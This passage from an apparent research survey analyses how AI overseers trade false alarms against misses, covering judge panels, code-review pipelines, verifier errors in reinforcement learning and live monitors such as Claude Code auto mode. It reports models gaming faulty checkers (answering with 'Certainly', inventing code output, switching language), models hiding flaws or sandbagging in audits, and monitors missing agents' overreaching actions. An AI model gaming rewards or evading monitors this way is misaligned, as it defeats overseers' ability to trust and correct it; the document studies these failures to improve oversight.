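Suppose three reviewers make independent errors, and each flags 10% of sound work and misses 30% of flawed work. If one reviewer's flag is enough for the group to flag an item, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But sound work passes only when none of them flags it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If all three must agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1³ = 0.1%, but the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. Under a majority rule, which requires at least two flags, the false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% and the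 miss rate is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

| Who must flag | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 10% | 30% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2.7% | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Going from the any-one rule to unanimity moves c by 2.4, more than most assigned roles did in the experiments above. All three rules also raise sensitivity, because three independent opinions contain more information than one. Voting discards some of that information, so if the reviewers instead reported their evidence on a scale and the developers averaged it, d' would be higher, at 1.8 × √3, or about 3.1.

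The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts can offset the effect of an adversarial role. The code reviewer assigned to act as a hostile examiner caught 96% of bugs and flagged 22% of sound changes. Three such examiners with independent errors would flag 52% of sound changes if one objection were enough to flag a change. If all three had to object, they would flag only 1% of sound changes and still catch 89% of bugs.

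In practice, the gain in sensitivity may not appear. In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) had four agents check 100 vulnerable samples of Python code and 102 repaired ones for security, correctness, performance and style problems. When the system flagged every sample that drew a warning from the security or correctness agent, it caught 82.7% of the vulnerable samples and flagged 85.0% of the repaired ones. When it used a weighted sum of all four verdicts instead, the rates were 37.7% and 35.3%. The choice of rule moved both rates by 45 points or more, but d' stayed close to zero, much as it did in VulTrial's mock court. Only 48.8% of the flags under the first rule were correct, and 49.5% of the samples were vulnerable, so picking samples at random would have worked as well. Rajan stresses that this rule caught more vulnerabilities than a model trained for the task.

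### When reviewers share their mistakes

The figures for three reviewers assume that one reviewer's error says nothing about the others'. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation φ,

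effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of nine judges is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, where 0.391 is φ, the correlation between the judges' errors. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors.

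Some items were ambiguous even to people, which may make the judges' errors look more alike than they would on clearer questions. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Choosing one judge per family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

Suppose the three reviewers all give the same verdict on 39% of items, as if they were one reviewer, and judge the rest independently. Each reviewer's error rates stay the same, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.39.

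| Who must flag | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 20.4% | 13.4% | 1.9 |
| Two of three | 5.6% | 24.9% | 2.3 |
| All three | 4.0% | 51.8% | 1.7 |

The any-one rule now misses five times as many flaws as it did with independent reviewers, and the unanimity rule produces forty times as many false alarms. Only the majority rule still has a clearly higher d' than one reviewer. Other patterns of shared error would give different figures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

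They also found that better judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses with an average accuracy of 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges had only 1.4 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Independence has to be weighed against accuracy, because a reviewer can be independent of the others simply by making more mistakes.

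Reading the same message before voting can also make reviewers share errors. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open models whether content was harmful. Judging alone, the average model flagged 36.4% of benign items. A majority vote reduced this to 21.6%, but would have reduced it to 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent. Hu and Qu then showed every model a message in which six invented peers gave the wrong answer. The average false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%. Majority voting raised it further, to 100%, because it corrects an error only when fewer than half of the reviewers make it.

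Part of this increase came from asking the models twice, since the average false-alarm rate was already 56.5% when the invented peers abstained. But models that disagreed with the peers also switched to "unsafe" far more often (75% of the time) than to "safe" (17%), so the panel's miss rate hardly changed. One reviewer's "unsafe" verdict may therefore sway the others more than a "safe" verdict would, which is a reason to collect the votes before any reviewer reads another's opinion.

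### Agreeable judges and the minority veto

If reviewers share a tendency to pass work, a majority vote will preserve it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 incorrect programs by school pupils. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (a false-alarm rate below 4%) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (a miss rate above 75%). Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

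Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least agreeable, catching 53.5% of invalid feedback and rejecting 16.2% of valid feedback. Its d', which measures how well it distinguished the two, was about 1.1, the same as that of a judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and rejects 4% of valid feedback. Gemini caught twice as many errors as such a judge would, mainly because it rejected feedback on less evidence.

Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, in which a few votes of "invalid" are enough to reject the feedback. These are the results for different numbers of votes:

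| Votes needed to reject | Invalid feedback caught | Valid feedback rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 14 | 74% | at most 42% |
| 4 of 14 (the minority veto) | 30.9% | 4.5% |
| Majority | 19.2% | not reported |
| All 14 | 2% | close to zero |

The first and last rows follow from the shares of feedback that all or none of the judges labelled correctly. The 42% is an upper limit because it includes cases where a judge returned no usable verdict. Even the any-one rule would have missed the 26% of invalid feedback that no judge objected to. If 14 judges who each caught 25% of the invalid feedback had made independent errors, they would all have missed only 0.75¹⁴ = 1.8% of it.

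The veto was most successful at estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. Such an estimate can be accurate even if the individual verdicts are unreliable. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and the veto's error rates imply that it wrongly accepted 5.2% of all items and wrongly rejected 4.2%, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Only about 36% of the feedback it rejected was invalid. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold, and the best threshold would probably differ for stricter judges or another task.

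Missing verdicts can also change the result. Judges failed to return a usable label in 9.7% of cases. The veto counts these as passes, while a similar-looking rule that requires ten "valid" votes counts them as objections. The second rule performed worse because most of the feedback was valid.

### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) combines reviewers with opposite assignments. Agarwal developed the procedure while using language models to look for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, when false AI-written reports were overwhelming software maintainers. Agents first search different parts of a program and propose possible defects, called candidates. Here, a candidate counts as flagged if it survives review and goes forward for disclosure, so rejecting a real defect is a miss.

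The candidates then pass through four stages:

1. In Stage A, one agent argues that the defect is real and two try to kill it. The two attackers see only the claim, not the defender's reasoning. One refutation based on the code is enough to kill the candidate, which also needs a plausible argument in its favour to survive.
2. In Stage B, two agents defend the candidate and three attack it. One defender and one attacker start without the earlier discussion, another of each has a full summary, and the third attacker is a stronger model with a selective summary.
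3. In Stage C, an agent tests the claim by running code. Other agents then challenge its severity rating, which they lowered in eight of nine measured cases.
4. In Stage D, a model from another family receives a short summary and the relevant places in the code, and makes its own critique.

In Stage A, a flag survives only if every attacker fails to kill it. If this rule applied to all five attackers in the first two stages, and each independently killed 10% of the flags on real defects, only 0.9⁵ = 59% of those flags would survive. The defenders are meant to reduce such losses.

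Over 31 days and seven targets, the process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. In two later campaigns that used the settled procedure, it rejected 25 of 30. The surviving findings included four vulnerabilities that received entries in the public CVE catalogue, and maintainers accepted several other fixes, which is good evidence that some of the survivors were real. The rejection rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because discarding 79% of candidates at random would produce the same rate. Nobody measured how many of the rejected candidates were real.

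The contribution of each stage is also uncertain. Agarwal assigned the kills to stages after the fact, and the procedure changed during the work. Stage A reportedly killed 63% of candidates and Stage B 42% of the rest. Those rates account for about 134 of the 135 kills, yet the critic from another model family reportedly killed about five more. This was a one-person field study, and no experiment removed one mechanism at a time.

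Unanimous reviewers can be wrong in either direction. In an early campaign involving more than 80 agents, ten reviewers, including a senior model acting as arbiter, all wrongly confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered versions and watching the program's responses. A new agent then compiled the library and ran three tests. The two wrong-key cases returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart, and the flaw did not exist. All the reviewers had made the same mistaken assumption about what happens after a message passes one of the checks. Stage C became mandatory because of this failure.

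The opposite happened with lcms2, a library for managing colour. Reviewers unanimously rejected a report of an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it, because they believed that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to search for different input dimensions, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The defect was real and later received a CVE entry. The reviewers could not correct this error themselves, and the report was reconsidered only because the person running the process intervened.

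Agarwal concludes that unanimity alone should not raise confidence. Two cases cannot support such a general claim, and Kohli's results count against it. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. But unanimous verdicts were still wrong about 9% of the time, far more than the 0.02% expected if the judges' errors had been independent.

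The evidence for fresh contexts and a second model family is mixed. Agarwal cites an earlier experiment in which a model reviewed work better in a new session than in the conversation that had produced it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reanalysed those data without a run of uncertain origin. The new session still had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, but the difference (28.6% against 27.1%) could have been chance.

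Song also tested pairs of reviews on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. A review by the model that wrote the work and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. This test also used an any-one rule, since an error counted as found if either reviewer reported it, and the two reviewers' false reports add up in the same way.

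### Objections that must cite evidence

Reviewers who discuss their findings can reach agreement without checking anything. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) studied a reviewer that examines code and a critic that examines the review. The two exchange text until they agree, and a third agent changes the code only after that.

The study compared the resulting reviews with human comments on 100 real proposed code changes. The original procedure had an F1 score of 0.457, below a single reviewer's 0.495. In one case study, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added a speculative one. In another, the critic raised a real problem but conceded when the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code.

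Qiu and Gill then gave the critic three options instead of a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. It could agree, disagree by citing code that contradicted the review, or raise a concern that it could not yet support. The reviewer had to revise its complaint if the critic cited code, and had to find code that confirmed or refuted the bug if the critic raised an unsupported concern. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the five methods tested.

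Qiu and Gill's rule makes someone look for evidence when an objection lacks it. This is more useful than forbidding such objections, which would probably reduce false alarms but would also discard real problems that a critic has noticed and cannot yet prove. F1 alone does not show whether the rule reduced misses, false alarms or both. Qiu and Gill also wrote the rule after studying failures on the benchmark they then used to test it, so the gain may be smaller on new code.

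The original procedure did better at improving programs. It solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for a single attempt and 82% for a system with five agents. Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of 500 real software issues, compared with 71.6% for one agent, but used about 4.5 times as much text. Invented concerns still caused harm. In one case, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic didn't dismiss the question as irrelevant, and the resulting change made a correct repair fail.

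### Who speaks last

The order of the arguments can affect the verdict even when their content stays the same. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a model answered reasoning questions, read one another's answers in a set order, and answered again. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 70.4% in the ordinary fixed order to 81.8% when the researchers put the correct answers last.

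Developers can't use this method directly, because they would have to know which answers are correct. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore tried putting the answer with the most support last, which raised accuracy only to 72.0%. This order could also strengthen an error that most of the agents share, because the last position has the most influence.

Later speakers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. In a test on three questions with two small Qwen models, the researchers presented 40 arguments for one answer followed by a growing number for the other. About 20 later arguments were enough to shift accuracy by 50 percentage points. If an overseer responds the same way, it would flag more when the prosecutor always speaks last and less when the defender does, but neither order would make it better at recognising flaws. Running both orders and averaging the verdicts should cancel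 any constant advantage from speaking last, just as having the advocates switch sides cancels the advantage of a more capable one. None of these experiments tested the order of prosecution and defence in an oversight task.

### A ready flagger and a strict refuter

A two-stage design uses opposite leans in sequence. The first reviewer flags anything suspicious, and a second tries to refute each flag. Let the first catch a share H₁ of flawed items and flag a share F₁ of sound ones. The refuter then lets a share H₂ of the correct flags and F₂ of the false ones stand. The final rates are

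hit rate = H₁ × H₂

false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂.

The refuter can't recover flaws the first reviewer missed, so the first reviewer has to flag readily. Suppose the first reviewer catches 95% of flawed items and flags 40% of sound ones, for a d' of 1.9. Without the strict role, and with a neutral criterion (c = 0), the same reviewer would catch 83% and flag 17%. The two-stage design makes fewer errors of both kinds than this neutral reviewer if the refuter keeps more than 83/95 = 87% of the correct flags and fewer than 17/40 = 43% of the false ones. If the refuter keeps 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones, the two stages together catch 85.5% of flawed items and flag 8% of sound ones.

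Adding a refuter that only demands more of the same evidence cannot beat the best single threshold. If both stages see identical evidence and differ only in their thresholds, every item that passes the refuter's higher threshold has already passed the lower one, so the outcome is the same as using the refuter alone. The second stage can improve on this only if it contributes something new, such as a test, another document or errors that differ from those of the first stage.

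*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) describes a second stage with such a source. Agents looked for security flaws in the software at the centre of mobile networks, and a second agent compared each suspected flaw with the technical specification. False reports fell from 62 to 19, and precision rose from 36.7% to 65.5%. These figures imply 36 correct reports both before and after the comparison, so H₂ was 100% and F₂ was 31%.

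*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) warns that a filter can raise precision by deleting reports while hiding how many of the deleted ones were real. In *ABSENTIA* (2026), a system for finding missing access checks in web applications, a first stage that examined each application route separately raised the number of known flaws found from 3 to 18 out of 30. A refuter then removed a third of the reports, which raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8% and changed the number of known flaws found by only one. But if those precision estimates hold for all the reports, the number of correct ones fell from 40.5 to about 34 for every 100 original reports. The refuter would then have kept about 84% of the correct reports and 55% of the false ones, so it would have separated the two much less well than the stable count of known flaws suggests.

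In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed warnings from programs that scan code for vulnerabilities, and wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. That is more than the 13% the refuter can lose in the example above. The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw. For five kinds of injection attack, where the agent could trace harmful input through the code, it dismissed at most 2.4% of real vulnerabilities. It dismissed far more when the danger was harder to see in the flow of data, sometimes because it assumed a protection that did not exist.

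## What false alarms and misses cost

The harm from an overseer's error depends on how its verdict is used. In training, verdicts change a model. In review, they take up people's time, and in live monitoring they stop an agent mid-task. A strict role that suits one use can do damage in another.

### Training on the verdicts

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Elasky and colleagues state a common view that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If so, a strict checker is the safe choice.

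Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case where errors strike at random. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − F and a wrong one earns 1 − H. The difference is

J = (1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F.

Training moves the model towards right answers when J is positive, makes no progress when J is zero, and makes the model worse when J is negative. In the equal-spread model, any overseer with some sensitivity has H above F at every threshold, so a strict role cannot reverse the direction of learning, but it can nearly stop learning. The most suspicious of Chen and colleagues' restaurant overseers, which flagged all of the flawed work and 96% of the sound work, would have a J of 0.04.

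Rad and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 programming problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by flipping correct verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| Errors during training | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% false alarms, 20% misses | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% false alarms, no misses | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| No false alarms, 70% misses | 0.3 | 14.6% |
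| 50% of each | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% false alarms, 60% misses | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At the same J, misses did slightly more damage than false alarms, and Rad and colleagues warn that misses are the more dangerous error. But their formula suggests that this depends on how good the model already is. The training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group, so the push towards right answers is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At the start, 87% of answers were wrong. At that rate, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives a σ of about 0.44, while one with the same J that rejects 70% of right answers gives a σ of about 0.19 and so a push more than twice as strong. If 87% of the answers were right, the two σ values would swap, and false alarms would slow learning more.

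In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried 25 combinations of false-alarm and miss rates, including ten pairs with the two rates swapped. The version with more false alarms did better in six pairs, the version with more misses did better in three, and one pair tied. Nearly every result came from a single run, and Plesner and colleagues conclude that the differences do not show that either error is generally preferable.

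Real checkers seldom err at random, and the common view has better support when errors are systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimals using a checker with one deliberate flaw. When the flaw caused false alarms, the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B started answering in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then got better at the arithmetic, but later than usual.

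Misses that the model could trigger did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word, and once every answer earned the reward, the reward could no longer improve the model. Another checker accepted any answer containing "python", and the model learned to write code it could not run and to make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 86% for an accurate checker. Accuracy was much lower with "python" because the code and made-up output replaced the model's ordinary working, which it kept when it used "Certainly".

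The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the second made fewer mistakes at first. A strict role that cuts misses from 10% to 1% may therefore do little good if the remaining 1% share a feature that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe one judge with which 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:".

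Some systematic misses are less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak tests of the kind developers use passed some faulty programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of such programs did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

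Besides withholding rewards, false alarms can slow training and lower the trained model's final accuracy. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based checker. Correcting these false alarms sped up learning and raised average final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. If a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model being trained can learn nothing in that subject.

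Misses are harder to discover than false alarms. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the data available during training are in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so developers need separate audits of correctness. Another option is to learn only from verdicts that can be trusted. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats rejections as reliable and acceptances as unproven. This suits a checker with few false alarms and many misses, such as a language model that caught only 9% to 13% of its own wrong answers to Olympiad problems.

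### People who receive the flags

When a flag goes to a person, a false alarm takes time to dismiss and gives the person a reason to take the next flag less seriously. A miss gives them a reason to be more careful and to distrust an overseer that reports nothing, but only if somebody finds the flaw. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

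Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how constant requests affect reviewers. Claude Code is a coding agent whose manual mode asks users to approve its actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, most of which are probably for harmless commands. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are not careless about everything.

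Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 requests may have been working faster from the start. The testers might also have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

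If attention does fall in this way, flagging more commands can mean stopping fewer dangerous ones. Suppose one overseer flags 90% of dangerous commands and few harmless ones, so its reviewer still catches 17% of the dangerous commands it flags. Together they stop about 15% of all dangerous commands. A second overseer flags everything, which tires its reviewer until they catch only 5% of the dangerous commands, so the pair stops only 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a simulation of reviewer fatigue, in which the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. It did not test real people.

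### Two bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws in a program. It resembles an assigned adversarial role because it rewards people for finding faults and often has no penalty for being wrong. AI has made plausible reports much easier to write.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, started a bounty for reports of security flaws in 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that the bounty had uncovered 81 real flaws and paid out over $90,000. By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. The project received about two reports a week, so the maintainers had to read roughly ten weeks' worth to find one real flaw. Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as AI slop. The remaining three-quarters or so were neither genuine nor obviously written by AI, although he suspected AI in many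 of those too.

LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that Stenberg next used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty programme, which used to find real flaws, to remove the incentive for false alarms. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes an email in which Stenberg explained the decision and mentioned that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours.

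HackerOne's pause of the Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 is a less clear case. The programme had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012 for finding flaws in shared software. Agarwal attributes the pause to more AI-assisted reports than staff could sort through. But HackerOne's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, describes a changed balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Correct reports also contribute to that imbalance. About 80% of payouts had gone to discovery and 20% to repairs, so better precision alone would not have solved the problem.

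### Watching agents at work

A live monitor has to act before the damage is done. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had monitors read records of coding agents one step at a time and flag harmful behaviour, such as stealing data or deleting a database. The test contained 108 harmful runs and 108 sound ones. A monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of the sound ones. If 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in the study's larger collection, about 60% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

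Most organisations would hope that far fewer of their agents' runs are harmful. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 runs at that base rate and at one in a thousand, along with those of a second monitor based on o4-mini, which caught 88% of harmful runs and flagged 0.9% of sound ones:

| Monitor | Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.1% | 773 | 37 | 515 | 60% |
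| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 559 | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 8.1% | 713 | 97 | 83 | 90% |
| o4-mini | 0.1% | 8.8 | 1.2 | 90 | 9% |

If one run in a thousand were harmful, someone would have to check about 60 flags from GPT-4.1-mini to find one harmful run. The two monitors distinguish harmful from harmless runs about equally well, with d' values of 3.3 and 3.5, and differ mainly in how much evidence they need before flagging a run. If the organisation used o4-mini instead, then in every 10,000 runs it would avoid about 470 false alarms and miss less than one extra harmful run.

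These projections are only as reliable as the false-alarm rates behind them. The 0.9% rate comes from one false alarm in 108 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. On a larger set with different scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4% of the sound runs and caught only 62% of the harmful ones, which would give a precision of 13% at the higher base rate. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because its scenarios were not used to develop the monitors.

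A monitor can also flag a harmful run too late or for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 85% of all harmful runs within three steps of the first harmful action, which was 89% of the harmful runs it caught. A monitor that matched the code against 847 fixed patterns caught 86% of harmful runs, but its timing was no better than chance, and it usually flagged something harmless before the agent had done anything wrong.

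### Error rates from a deployed monitor

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the false alarm and miss rates of a monitor in actual use. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. In the first stage, the model is told to err towards blocking and gives an immediate yes or no. If it flags the action, a second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted.

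| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The second stage kept about 89% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. The two stages together therefore flag fewer actions than the first stage alone, and they also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones better. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

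Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. The agent receives the objection and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. On harmless work, the first stage alone would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, while the full system would need about 5,000. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, only about 17% of the full system's blocks would be correct, but about five unnecessary retries for each dangerous action caught may be acceptable.

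These rates do not hold for every kind of task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up branches or cancel jobs without saying which. Auto mode missed 81% of the 142 actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the 111 acceptable ones. It blocked both kinds about equally often, so its d' was about zero. Some of the missed actions may never have reached the monitor, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without a check.

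Later changes are harder to assess. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with invented cases. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, and the monitor's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report whether false alarms on ordinary work changed, so some of the improvement could have come from the monitor flagging actions more readily.

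### Release decisions and accusations

A miss before release can do more harm than any other error, because millions of people may then use the flawed model. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, which makes the harm harder to undo. Live monitors may still catch some of what the audit missed, though a model that has learned to hide a flaw from auditors may also hide it from monitors.

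A false accusation delays a sound model and uses up the auditors' time. In the auditing game on sandbagging, where models hid what they could do, the blue team ran out of time to train one of the benign models it suspected. Developers may also try to train away the nonexistent fault. This can only change whatever raised the suspicion, much as Egashira and colleagues' model stopped using English to satisfy a faulty checker. If developers use the auditor's objections as the training signal, a flawed model may also learn to avoid the signs the auditor looks for while keeping the flaw, which would make the next audit more likely to miss it.

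Nobody has reliably measured the consequences of false alarms and misses. Even so, there is a reason to separate the decision to investigate a model from the decision to retrain it. An unnecessary investigation takes a limited amount of time, but unnecessary retraining can make a sound model worse.

### When people stop using the overseer

False alarms can make oversight less safe if they lead people to switch it off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Suppose that users who keep the checks on refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and that bypassed sessions are no riskier than others. Asking people to approve everything would then stop about 10% of dangerous commands. In the testers' experiment, auto mode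 blocked 89% of them.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between a strict overseer and a lenient one. The first stage of auto mode alone catches 93.4% of overreaching actions, compared with 83% for the full system. If everyone left the full system on, the first stage alone would protect people better only if they kept it on for more than 89% of their work (83/93.4). They might not, because it raises 21 times as many false alarms. Anthropic's figures don't separate people who bypass checks because of false alarms from those who find any interruption annoying.

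This argument is weaker where people review carefully or can't turn the overseer off. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already examines every action, and still recommends checking important changes to live systems by hand.

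## Setting the balance between false alarms and misses

An organisation that can estimate even roughly how bad a false alarm and a miss would be can work out how readily its overseer should flag. It can use the same calculation to judge whether an assigned role is worth having when the role changes only how readily the overseer flags.

### The probability at which to flag

Suppose that an overseer thinks an item is flawed with probability q. If it passes the item, the expected cost is q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. If it flags the item, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

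q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the overseer should flag many items that it thinks are probably sound. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to express them in money. C_miss is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct flag, so if people spend an hour confirming each correct flag, C_miss is lower by the cost of that hour.

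The same reasoning works when there is a third option, such as asking a person. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Mozilla, where a failed automatic test means either that a change broke the program or that the test is unreliable. Dismissing a real fault wastes two hours of developers' time, withdrawing a sound change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. Asking a person takes the least time on average when the probability of a real fault is between 12.5% and 75%. Dismissing the failure is better below that range, and withdrawing the change is better above it.

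The rule works only if q is accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) describes a medical screening test in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. A patient with a 40% chance of disease should be flagged, but an overconfident model estimates 23%, so the patient isn't flagged. Because this kind of distortion doesn't change the order of the patients, someone who discovers it can correct for it by lowering the threshold on the model's estimate to 11%.

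### The best criterion

The best criterion c follows from the same rule. In the equal-spread model, evidence of strength x is e^(d'x) times as common among flawed items as among sound ones. Multiplying this by b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate, gives the odds that the item is flawed. The overseer should flag when those odds exceed C_FA/C_miss, which means when e^(d'x) is greater than

β = ((1 − b)/b) × (C_FA/C_miss).

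Taking logarithms extends the earlier formula for the highest accuracy to unequal costs:

c* = ln(β)/d'.

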